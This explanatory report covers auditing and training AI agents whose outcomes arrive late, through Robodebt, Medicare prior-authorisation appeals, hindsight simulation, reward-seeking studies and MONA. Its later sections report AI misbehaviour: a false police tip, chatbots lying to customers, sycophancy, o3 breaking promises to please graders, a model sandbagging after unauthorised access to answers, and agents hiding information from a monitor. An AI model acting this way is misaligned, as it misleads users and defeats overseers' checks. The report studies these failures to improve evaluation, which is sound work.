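Australia's government also averaged incomes, on a larger scale. Its Robodebt scheme sought to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year by comparing what people had told the welfare office with their tax records. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator, notes that the scheme relied heavily on averaging. If a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then truthfully reported no income during six months on benefits, averaging would make it seem that they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year. The government would then demand some of the benefits back.

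Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and could ask employers for information. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the income figure themselves, according to Self-Employed Australia, which quotes the royal commission into the scheme. If they didn't, the system automatically raised a debt, sometimes with a 10% penalty. Anyone who no longer had payslips from five years earlier would have found it hard to object.

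The robodebt scheme's early totals would have looked impressive. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

Officials had noticed the legal problem before the Robodebt scheme began. The Department of Social Services raised the need to change the law in January and February 2015, according to the legal journal LSJ. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Tribunals also rejected income averaging in numerous individual appeals, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice*. The government nevertheless kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019, and the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that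 year.

The New Daily (2023) reports that Robodebt wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people and that the settlement with victims was A$1.2 billion. Robodebt has no error rate comparable to Michigan's, because the government cancelled every debt based even partly on averaging, including any that people owed. Refunds could not repair all the harm. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

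Appeals in both places corrected individual cases but didn't lead the agency to correct its method. If either agency had counted the reasons it was losing appeals, it could have found the common cause much earlier.

### Why appeals are a poor measure of accuracy

Even careful records of appeals leave out everyone who doesn't appeal. Medicare Advantage has good enough data to show how much this matters. Medicare is the US health programme for people who are over 65 or disabled, and private insurers provide the cover in the Advantage version. They often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before the patient gets it. Insurers use staff, contractors and sometimes AI to review these requests, and the published totals don't separate the three.

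KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those appealed. Out of every 1,000 denials, then, 115 were appealed and about 93 were overturned at least in part. The number of wrong denials per 1,000 could be anywhere from 93, if all 885 unappealed denials were correct, to 978, if none were.

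In general, if people appeal a share a of denials and win a share v of the appeals, the true share of wrong denials lies between

a·v and a·v + (1 − a)

as long as the appeal rulings are themselves correct. For 2024 this gives a range from 9.3% to 97.8%. The width of the range is 1 − a, or 88.5 percentage points, and it does not depend on how many appeals succeed.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. The insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received, so the same calculation is not possible for that year.

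Figures for care after a hospital stay come from two 2026 reports, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), and *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*, by KFF.

| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Possible share of wrong denials |
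|---|---|---|---|
| All services | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

Patients win nearly all their appeals of nursing facility denials but only about a third of their appeals of long-term care hospital denials. Yet the ranges of possible error rates overlap so much that either kind of denial could be wrong more often.

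The success rate of appeals can differ from the error rate because people are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor with time to help. An insurer may also reverse a denial that was reasonable when it was made, because the doctor has since sent in a missing document. KFF points out that insurers also have a motive to reverse denials, since a denial they uphold goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there harms the plan's public rating. When few patients appeal, reversing their denials may cost the insurer less than upholding them.

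### Re-deciding a random sample

A more reliable method is to pick denials at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and have independent experts decide them again. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this with requests that 15 large insurers had denied in the first week of June 2019. Medical coding experts checked 247 of them against Medicare's coverage rules, and a doctor reviewed those that depended on medical need. If the doctor thought the treatment was necessary, a panel of three doctors had to agree before it counted as necessary.

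The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules, with a 95% interval from 8.9% to 19.3%. In one case, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years, a restriction that Medicare does not have.

Appeals alone would have revealed very little about how many denials were wrong in 2019. Patients appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, so the true share of wrong denials could have been anywhere from about 6% to 99%. The reviewers narrowed that range to about 10 percentage points by reading 247 files. They also found that insurers had reversed only about one in five of the wrong denials within three months.

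Treating the success rate of appeals as the error rate would have overestimated errors about sixfold. In Michigan, the same method would have given an accurate estimate, since judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed and the state's first review found that 93% of findings were wrong. Only an audit could have shown how closely the success rate of appeals matched the error rate in each case.

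Insurers disputed what the 13.3% meant. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) reports their trade group's reply that plans approve most requests and that wrong denials often result from unclear Medicare guidance. The inspector general partly agreed, because the guidance was too vague to settle whether insurers could apply some of their additional medical criteria. The reviewers also knew that an insurer had denied each request, and why. Auditors can limit the influence of this knowledge by mixing approvals in with denials and hiding the original decisions.

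An agency that already has appeal results can save work by sampling only the denials that nobody appealed. If reviewers find that a share w of those were wrong, the overall estimate is

a·v + (1 − a)·w

If reviewers had checked 250 unappealed denials from 2024 and found 10% of them wrong, the estimated overall error rate would be about 18%, with a 95% interval from 15% to 21%.

US states routinely run audits of this sort in unemployment insurance, taking random samples of their decisions every week. They began sampling denials in August 2001, according to the Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet*. In an example report from the department, a state checks 128 of 24,304 denials of one type and estimates that 11.6% were wrong, plus or minus 6 percentage points.

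An undated Department of Labor notice puts the cost of the national programme at $18.9 million a year and the average time per response at about ten hours, or roughly $400 per response. At that rate, an audit of 250 files would cost about $100,000, and more if three doctors had to discuss the difficult ones. The figure is approximate because the notice assumes 476,000 hours of work a year, while Department of Labor (2015) estimated 293,000.

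Auditing a sample of files is a fairly small expense for an organisation with a busy AI agent, because precision depends on how many files the auditors check and hardly at all on how many decisions the agent makes. An agent that decides a million claims needs no larger sample than one that decides 25,000. Auditors can also start in the agent's first week instead of waiting for appeals. But they can't learn how the patient got on without the walker, since they judge only whether the denial followed the rules.

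Audits have to cover approvals too. People who receive money they aren't entitled to have no reason to appeal, so if an agency scored an AI agent by the appeals it lost, an agent that approved everyone would get a perfect score. A lender has the opposite problem, because it sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. The weekly unemployment samples include payments as well as denials. In Michigan, 21% of unemployment payments were improper in 2025, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*, and appeals would have revealed few of the overpayments among them.

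### Medicare's AI pilot

In traditional Medicare, the government pays for treatment directly and has rarely required approval in advance. Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model) has required prior approval for 13 services in six states. Private companies use AI to help review the requests. They may approve a request using software alone, but a human clinician has to review every denial.

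CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, cites an estimate that waste accounts for 25% of US health spending. For prior authorisation, it chose services it considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Medical Economics quotes CMS administrator Mehmet Oz arguing that fast technology and experienced clinicians together can spare patients unnecessary procedures. KFF reports that an earlier prior authorisation requirement for non-emergency ambulance rides saved Medicare about $650 million over four years.

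Companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot are supposed to decide routine prior authorization requests within three days. The company in charge in Texas says it issues most of its approvals the same day, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Other states have had long delays. EFF, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records and found one request that had gone unanswered for 83 days. The University of Washington's medical system reported average waits of 15 to 20 days, according to RISE's *Another report finds WISeR pilot causing longer delays*.

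Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies in the first three months. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, and Arizona's had sent no letters. Both companies blamed start-up problems, and Arizona's said these had not affected its clinical reviews. Paperwork problems can still leave patients waiting a long time in pain or making a wasted journey. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drove two and a half hours for a spinal injection, learned on arrival that he now needed approval, and had to make the trip again.

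Delays are much easier to measure than the accuracy of the decisions. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one of them denied more than it approved. They may have wrongly denied many requests, or there may have been as much overuse as CMS suspected. In Texas, 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review, so physicians approved more than half of the requests that had not passed the first stage. They may have been correcting mistakes, or the first stage may refer every unclear case to them. The final denial rate of 16% is about twice that of Medicare Advantage, but lower than the 23% in traditional Medicare's older prior authorisation programmes in 2024.

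Appeals will probably reveal even less here than in Medicare Advantage. Under the rules set out in Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), the appeal is against Medicare's refusal to pay a claim, so a patient who forgoes the procedure after the company says no has no claim to appeal. In 2022, patients and providers appealed only 6.4% of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare.

The companies receive a share of the savings when a request does not lead to a paid claim, and lose it if the patient wins an appeal. A wrong denial that nobody appeals therefore earns them as much as a correct one. According to official answers posted by Warren County, New Jersey, CMS will audit the companies' decisions, reduce payments for inaccurate ones, and may remove companies that make too many mistakes. EFF found that low quality scores cut payments by only 5 to 10%.

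Mistaken approvals are even harder to detect, because patients have no reason to complain about them, even if they cost Medicare money. About a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was.

In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) asked CMS for the number of denials and appeals in each state. Those figures would show how many people are affected, but having independent doctors decide a random sample of approvals and denials again would test accuracy much better. Congress did not wait for such a review before voting on WISeR. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted along party lines in July to keep the pilot, and opponents may now try to cut off its funding.

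### A false tip to the police

An agent can also do something wrong that no one is in a position to appeal. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to an October 2026 article in Fortune, detecting and reporting the incident took two months, which the police called "unacceptable". The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but a more convincing one could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

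Random audits usually miss rare actions like this. If one run in 10,000 includes a false report to an outside body, a sample of 250 runs has about a 2.5% chance of containing one. A developer would need to check every run, for example with an automatic alert whenever an agent submits a form on a website outside its task.

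## Training agents on rewards that arrive early

Developers use scores to audit agents and also to train them towards whatever behaviour scores well. A flawed score does more damage in training than in an audit, because it affects how the agent behaves as well as what the evaluator believes about it.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the board game Go, the reward can simply be whether the model won. Most delegated work has no such clear result, so developers often rely on people's opinions, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, break it into three steps:

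1. People compare pairs of responses and pick the one they prefer.
2. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a score that predicts people's choices.
3. The main model produces new responses, and reinforcement learning pushes it towards those that the reward model scores highly.

If R_A and R_B are the scores of two responses, the reward model typically assumes that

P(people prefer A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(R_A − R_B)))

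where β sets how consistent people's choices are. With β = 1, a response that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. People usually choose as soon as they have read the responses, so the reward model learns what appeals to them at that moment.

### Why developers train on quick scores

Suppose a hospital wants to train its discharge agent on whether patients stay out of hospital for six months. It has to run the agent and wait for the outcomes before each adjustment, which allows two rounds of learning a year. If a program checked the agent's plans against the guidelines instead, and each round took ten minutes, the hospital could run 144 rounds a day. The hospital could also start a new group of patients every week to get weekly outcomes, but they would always come from the agent as it was six months earlier.

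The hospital also has to work out which of the agent's actions deserve credit or blame. The agent might take 40 actions, such as sending messages, booking appointments and phoning the patient, before the patient returns to hospital in the fourth month. The reward is a single number for all 40. Simple training methods give each action an equal share of the credit or blame and rely on large numbers of patients to average out the mistakes.

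Those numbers can be very large. If a phone call on the third day lowered the six-month readmission rate from 15% to 14%, a researcher would need about 19,400 patients with the call and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, by the sample-size formula that applied to the Kenyan trial. Reinforcement learning has to find the same small effect among all the falls, infections and family troubles that also send people back to hospital, although it doesn't need statistical significance before each adjustment. A reviewer who checks whether the agent phoned the patient can give it credit the same day, but must already know that phone calls help.

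Many training methods also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives 500 steps later counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. Developers can set γ to 1, but then every action gets credit for everything that happens afterwards, including events it did not affect.

### When a model searches for a high score

Medical researchers and technology companies mostly validated their surrogates on changes made for ordinary reasons, such as a new drug or a different ranking formula. They had not searched thousands of variants for the one that raised the surrogate most, which is roughly what training does. A surrogate that predicts well across ordinary changes may fail under such a search. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target.

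How much search matters depends on the kind of errors in the early measure. Suppose a developer has 1,000 versions of an agent. The early measure and the true outcome both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) across these versions, and the correlation between them is 0.5. If we count both in standard deviations from the average, the version with the highest early score will be at about 3.24. Its expected true outcome is the score times the correlation:

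0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62

The improvement in the score is twice what the developer gets, but 1.62 standard deviations is still a large gain. More search would increase it, since the average gain rises from 0.77 for the best of 10 versions to 2.43 for the best of a million.

This works because the errors are pure chance, so the version with the highest score is usually a good one that was also lucky. Suppose that 3 of the 1,000 versions use a trick: they fill their discharge plans with references to guidelines, which impresses reviewers and adds 5 standard deviations to the early score. One of the three will almost certainly come first. Before the trick, the best of three versions is only about 0.85 standard deviations above average, so its expected true gain is 0.42, minus whatever harm the trick does to patients.

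| Version with the highest early score | Early score | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Errors are pure chance | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Trick that does patients no harm | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Trick that costs patients 0.42 | 5.8 | 0 |
| Trick that costs patients 2 | 5.8 | −1.6 |

A validation study would probably give little warning. Even in the last row, the correlation across all 1,000 versions falls only from 0.50 to 0.45. An evaluator who followed up 50 versions at random would have an 86% chance of including none that use the trick.

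In the last row, the search produced a surrogate paradox by picking the few versions where the measure is most wrong. A smaller search would have been safer, because a developer who took the best of 10 versions from the same pool would find the trick only about 3% of the time and could expect a true gain of around 0.7. Technology companies have found that effects rarely change direction, but their product teams usually choose among a handful of ideas, while a training run can score millions of attempts.

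Training also makes a trick more common over time. If 3 in 1,000 attempts use the trick at first, and each round doubles the ratio of attempts that use it to attempts that don't, about three-quarters of attempts will use it after ten rounds.

A habit can spread in this way even if it does nothing to earn the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy model that chooses from a fixed table of actions. Each action had a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and some actions also had a trait that the reward ignored. When the trait was more common among good actions, training made it more frequent, and when it was more common among bad actions, training made it rarer. If no action had the trait, it could not spread. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, predicted these changes closely. In its basic form it is

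change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

where z is the trait and w is how strongly selection favours each action. So if careful discharge plans happen to be longer, training on reviewers' ratings will tend to make plans longer, whether or not patients benefit from the length.

Developers can miss the shortcuts a model learns in training if they watch only its usual performance score. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled tests in which language models learned shortcuts such as overstating how certain an answer was, copying text to satisfy an automatic metric, and behaving safely only in situations that resembled a test. In some cases the score held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also became harder to remove once a model had learned them.

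### Shopping advice that customers regret

Liang and colleagues tested what happens when the reward depends on how satisfied people are at the end of a conversation. They trained chatbots to give advice in three settings: an online marketplace, restaurant recommendations and a platform for online courses. In each conversation, a customer can choose one of three options or none. Every option has a price and eight features, and only the chatbot can see the full list. A customer who needs a television with 8K resolution therefore has to ask which ones have it. The list gives no information for some features, and an honest chatbot would have to admit that it doesn't know.

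The chatbots were small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots, made its choices and then judged which of two conversations gave better service. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons to train the chatbots in each setting.

They also calculated how well the customer had really done. In the marketplace, this true utility is:

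- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the customer buys a product without the required feature;
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

A customer who pays $1,250 when a suitable television was available for $1,000 gets a true utility of 0.8. The researchers put satisfaction ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 so that they could be compared with utility. As training went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. By the end, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction of 0.97 and an average utility of −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, in at least 71% of cases customers must have bought something unsuitable and would have been better off buying nothing.

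In one example, the chatbot told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A different method, which trains directly on the comparisons without a reward model, also ended with negative utility (−0.51). In the restaurant and course settings, where the researchers put utility on a scale from 0 to 1, utility again fell while satisfaction rose.

Liang and colleagues explain this by noting that customers rate the chatbot at the end of the conversation, when they can only predict how the purchase will turn out, and that much of the information they use comes from the chatbot. The chatbot can raise its rating by recommending a good product or by making a bad one sound good. If no suitable product is available, exaggerating may be the only way to get a high rating.

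Their remedy, hindsight simulation, delays the customer's feedback. After the customer decides, a language model simulates what happens next, for example that the new television lacks 8K resolution. The customer judges the service only after seeing this outcome. The simulator does not use the conversation, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated television by exaggerating. With this feedback, Llama-2-7B's average utility rose to 0.18, while satisfaction was a more modest 0.41. The simulator doesn't have to be very accurate. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the researchers used the small chatbot model itself as the simulator.

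A simulation also has to cover enough time. Liang and colleagues prove that if each period counts γ times as much as the one before, feedback based on N periods can miss at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two pieces of advice. If the periods are months and γ is 0.9, feedback based on six months could miss up to 48% of that difference, and feedback based on two years up to 7%.

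The researchers then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, 100 per version. Participants received a shopping list with a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and they could return it. Everyone gave a second rating at the end.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight simulation |
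|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

An evaluator who rated the two chatbots at the end of the conversation would have found them equally good. For the version with immediate feedback, that rating had no significant correlation with true utility, so it would not have helped anyone tell good advice from bad.

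Training in the marketplace also had some effect on other tasks. On a set of tests for made-up information, Llama-3-8B scored 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback, and 0.50 after training with hindsight. The drop is tiny, but the gain suggests that the chatbot learned something about honesty that applies outside the marketplace.

These results call for caution because the models were small and are now old, and all the feedback used in training came from a simulated customer. The user study had 200 participants but covered only 10 shopping scenarios, with replies the researchers had generated beforehand, so it was closer to a comparison of 10 pairs of scripts. The future was also unusually easy to simulate because it depended on listed facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. A discharged patient's next six months would be much harder to simulate.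 Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

A similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using every week. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to make the default personality more intuitive, but withdrew the update a week later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. For this update, it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

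OpenAI said it would change how it collects feedback and give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to adjust its training and the model's system prompt to discourage flattery, let more users test models before release, and add evaluations for similar problems.

OpenAI offers its own diagnosis of what caused the flattery but no measurements to support it. The chatbot experiments make that diagnosis more believable because the researchers varied when the feedback came. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide than a thumbs-up, but users can stay satisfied with bad advice until they notice the harm. For example, a user whose chatbot praises a poor business plan may stay pleased until the money runs out.

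The flattery was also obvious to anyone who read the replies, and OpenAI undid the change within days. If the update had instead made the model's advice on pensions slightly worse, users might have kept giving it a thumbs-up for years.

### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

The shopping chatbots learned to do one thing that their graders liked. A more capable model might learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards in each situation and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and measures it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

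Reward-seeking is hard to detect during training because a model trying to get a high score acts the same as one trying to do the job whenever the grader rewards good work. To separate the two, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, meant to change what each copy believed. One set indicated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other reversed these preferences. Both copies then received the same job. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preferences in the instructions because models often recognise such a statement as a test.

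In one task, the model can finish only by breaking a promise it made to its supervisor. The researchers gave this task to two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of a training run.

| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
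| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the belief that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour most.

The researchers also tested the models on 14 sets of coding tasks, using invented preferences about trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. Later checkpoints more often followed the grader when it disagreed with users or developers. The models' choices changed much less during training when the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, so the late checkpoints seem to have become more responsive to the grader in particular, not just more suggestible.

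In another experiment, the researchers compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy that someone else had trained to cheat on coding tests. The original shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the copy by 86. Training a model to exploit one kind of grader apparently made it more responsive to graders in general.

The o3 checkpoints came from a run that aimed only to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so these figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This kind of training evidently does not always produce reward-seeking, though a project on one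 other model can't show how common it is.

Reward-seeking may appear in some models because their training is varied. A model trained on many tasks gains more from working out what each grader rewards than from learning a trick that fools a single grader. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at the start. This is still a hypothesis about real models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published in December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could eventually let a developer find out whether variety, a weak grader or something else causes reward-seeking, and change that part of the training.

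For delegated work, the concern is what an agent does where the grader can't check. A reward-seeking discharge agent would phone its patients if it believed that reviewers checked the call log, and might stop if it believed that they didn't. Its early scores would be excellent but would provide little evidence of how it behaves in the months that no reviewer looks at. It might even avoid scoring too well, so as not to raise suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

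### Rewarding steps that an expert approves

One alternative is to have an expert judge each of the agent's steps by how useful it is likely to be later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this with a limit on how far ahead the training looks. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that brings the largest total of

reward now + γ × (next reward) + γ² × (reward after that) + …

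MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, favours the action that brings the largest total of

reward now + approval

The approval is the expert's estimate of how much the step improves the chances of success. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the expert. It gains nothing by preparing a trick for later, because later rewards don't count towards earlier steps. Rewarding each action straight away also removes most of the credit problem.

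Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a two-stage programming task. The agent wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and its final reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. It then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it passed fewer of its own tests but did better on a separate set it had not written.

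In a simulated lending job, ordinary training led the agent to pass forbidden information from one stage to the next in a form its monitor did not detect. MONA prevented this as well. The experiments were simple, and the two that used language models had only two stages. For the programming job, the researchers also had to tell the model to program badly at first so that training had something to improve.

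MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy that the expert doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A program trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. The method also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering a user. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose tricks they thought developers could usually still detect and correct.

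Delayed outcomes add a further problem because the expert's foresight may be wrong. In 1987, many heart specialists would have approved of every step that suppressed premature heartbeats. An agent trained on their approval would have learned to prescribe the drugs that the arrhythmia trial later found to be deadly.

Farquhar and colleagues argue against trying to improve the approval by showing the expert what happened next, as hindsight simulation does. When they based the approval in the lending job on simulated decisions instead of an opinion about the step itself, the agent found a way to influence those decisions, and the forbidden information got through again. They think it is safer to rely on foresight and deal with flattery in other ways, such as better tools for checking individual answers.

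The two teams' results are compatible because one outcome was a better measure of good work than the other. The shopping outcome was whether customers got what they needed, so an agent that improved it was doing its job. In the lending job, the researchers built the data so that using the forbidden information made decisions look more accurate. Hindsight helps when the outcome is close to what people want and the agent can't get a good result by unacceptable means. If the agent can, training with hindsight rewards it for using those means.

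Better forecasters do not fully avoid this problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market, where people bet on future events, might notice a hidden trick and correctly predict that it will earn a high score. The expert would then approve the step without knowing why it looked promising.

### Training on questions with known answers

A developer can also get late outcomes without waiting by using old cases. Suppose a bank has the files of 50,000 loans from 2018 to 2022. It shows a model each file as it was on the day of the decision, asks for the chance of repayment, and rewards the answer according to what the borrower went on to do. The model can learn from several years of outcomes within days. A common form of reward is

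reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where p is the model's stated probability and y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise. This encourages honest probabilities. If the true chance of repayment is 70%, a model that answers 70% earns 0.79 on average, while one that answers 90% earns 0.75.

The model may have already learned some of the answers, as GPT-5.6 Luna had for share prices in 2022. This is less likely with private loan files than with questions about elections or well-known companies. Old cases can also go out of date. A model trained only on cases from years of low interest rates may badly misjudge borrowers when rates are high.

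The larger difficulty is that this method trains a model to predict outcomes rather than to choose actions. The old files record what happened after the bank's own decisions. They don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, or what would have happened if an agent had offered a smaller loan or called the borrower in the third month. The method suits questions whose answers don't depend on what the agent does, such as whether it will rain or which company will win a contract.

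The bank could use the trained predictor to grade an agent that acts, but this brings back the problem of search. Suppose past borrowers who mentioned their savings were more likely to repay. An agent that the predictor rewards for writing loan summaries may learn to mention savings in every summary. The predictor was accurate on files written by loan officers who were not trying to raise its scores, so it may be less accurate on the agent's summaries.

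### Waiting for the real outcome

The remaining option is to train on real outcomes despite the delay. This is most realistic for frequent outcomes that arrive within days or weeks, such as whether a customer returns a purchase. It is impractical for the discharge agent, which would get only two rounds a year and need tens of thousands of patients for each lesson. The agent's experiments would also expose patients to worse care, since reinforcement learning has to try worse actions to find better ones.

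Agents can game rewards based on real outcomes too. If an agent is rewarded when a patient does not return within six months, it can earn the reward by talking sick patients out of coming back. It also earns the reward if a patient dies at home. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for profit, another real outcome, that learns to send ransom emails. If its developer then trains it against a program that scans for malicious code, it may learn to disguise the code. Waiting longer to measure the outcome gives such an agent more steps in which to influence what people measure.

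A hospital might therefore do better to train on early rewards and use readmissions only to choose among a few finished versions of the agent. The best of five versions is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the measure used to choose it, so this choice is far less likely to favor a rare trick than training that searches through millions of attempts. The hospital would still need enough patients on each version to tell the five apart, and it would have to keep all five running for six months.

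## Tracking outcomes after the agent has been replaced

If a hospital spends six months comparing five versions of its discharge agent, the developer may have withdrawn the best one by the time the results are in. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in workshops held by NIST, the US standards agency, named vendors' rapid releases as an obstacle to monitoring.

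A hypothetical insurer uses an AI agent to settle household claims, such as those for burst pipes and stolen bicycles. It gets 60,000 claims a year and judges the agent by the share that customers reopen within twelve months, usually because a repair failed or the payment was too small. Version A runs from January to June 2027 and version B from July to December. The last of version A's results arrive in June 2028, six months after version B is retired.

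### What carries over to the next version

Neither version A's average result nor its clean record carries over to version B. If customers reopened 5% of version A's claims, they might reopen 3% or 10% of version B's. If version A handled 20,000 claims without leaking anyone's bank details, its true leak rate is probably below 3 in 20,000, but this puts no limit on version B's rate.

The link between early measures and late results is more durable. Suppose customers who phone again within two weeks go on to reopen 20% of their claims, and other customers reopen 4%. People with a leaking ceiling will probably phone whichever version paid them. If 10% of version B's customers phone again, the insurer can predict after two weeks that

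0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 4% = 5.6%

of its claims will reopen. The prediction fails if version B sounds so certain that customers with a real problem don't bother to phone. The insurer should therefore check the two percentages again whenever a version's results come in.

Evaluators can turn an agent's known mistakes into tests for its replacements. If version A paid to repaint ceilings without asking whether the leak had stopped, the insurer can save those claim files and run every later version on them. These tests catch old mistakes that recur, but not new ones.

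An insurer that has stored complete files can also run a new version on old claims. Suppose version C makes the same decision as version A on 9,200 of 10,000 old claims, and customers reopened 368 of those. Nobody knows how the other 800 would have turned out under version C, so its rate on these claims could be anywhere from 3.7% to 11.7%. The range is wide, but the insurer now knows which 800 files its staff should read. The method assumes that the same decision would have had the same result. This is less likely if the agent also talks to customers, because a version that asks different questions will produce different files.

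### Comparing versions that ran at different times

Throughout both periods, the insurer sends a random 10% of claims to its staff as a holdout group.

| Claims reopened within twelve months | Agent | Staff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A, January to June | 5% | 6% | −1 point |
| Version B, July to December | 7% | 9% | −2 points |

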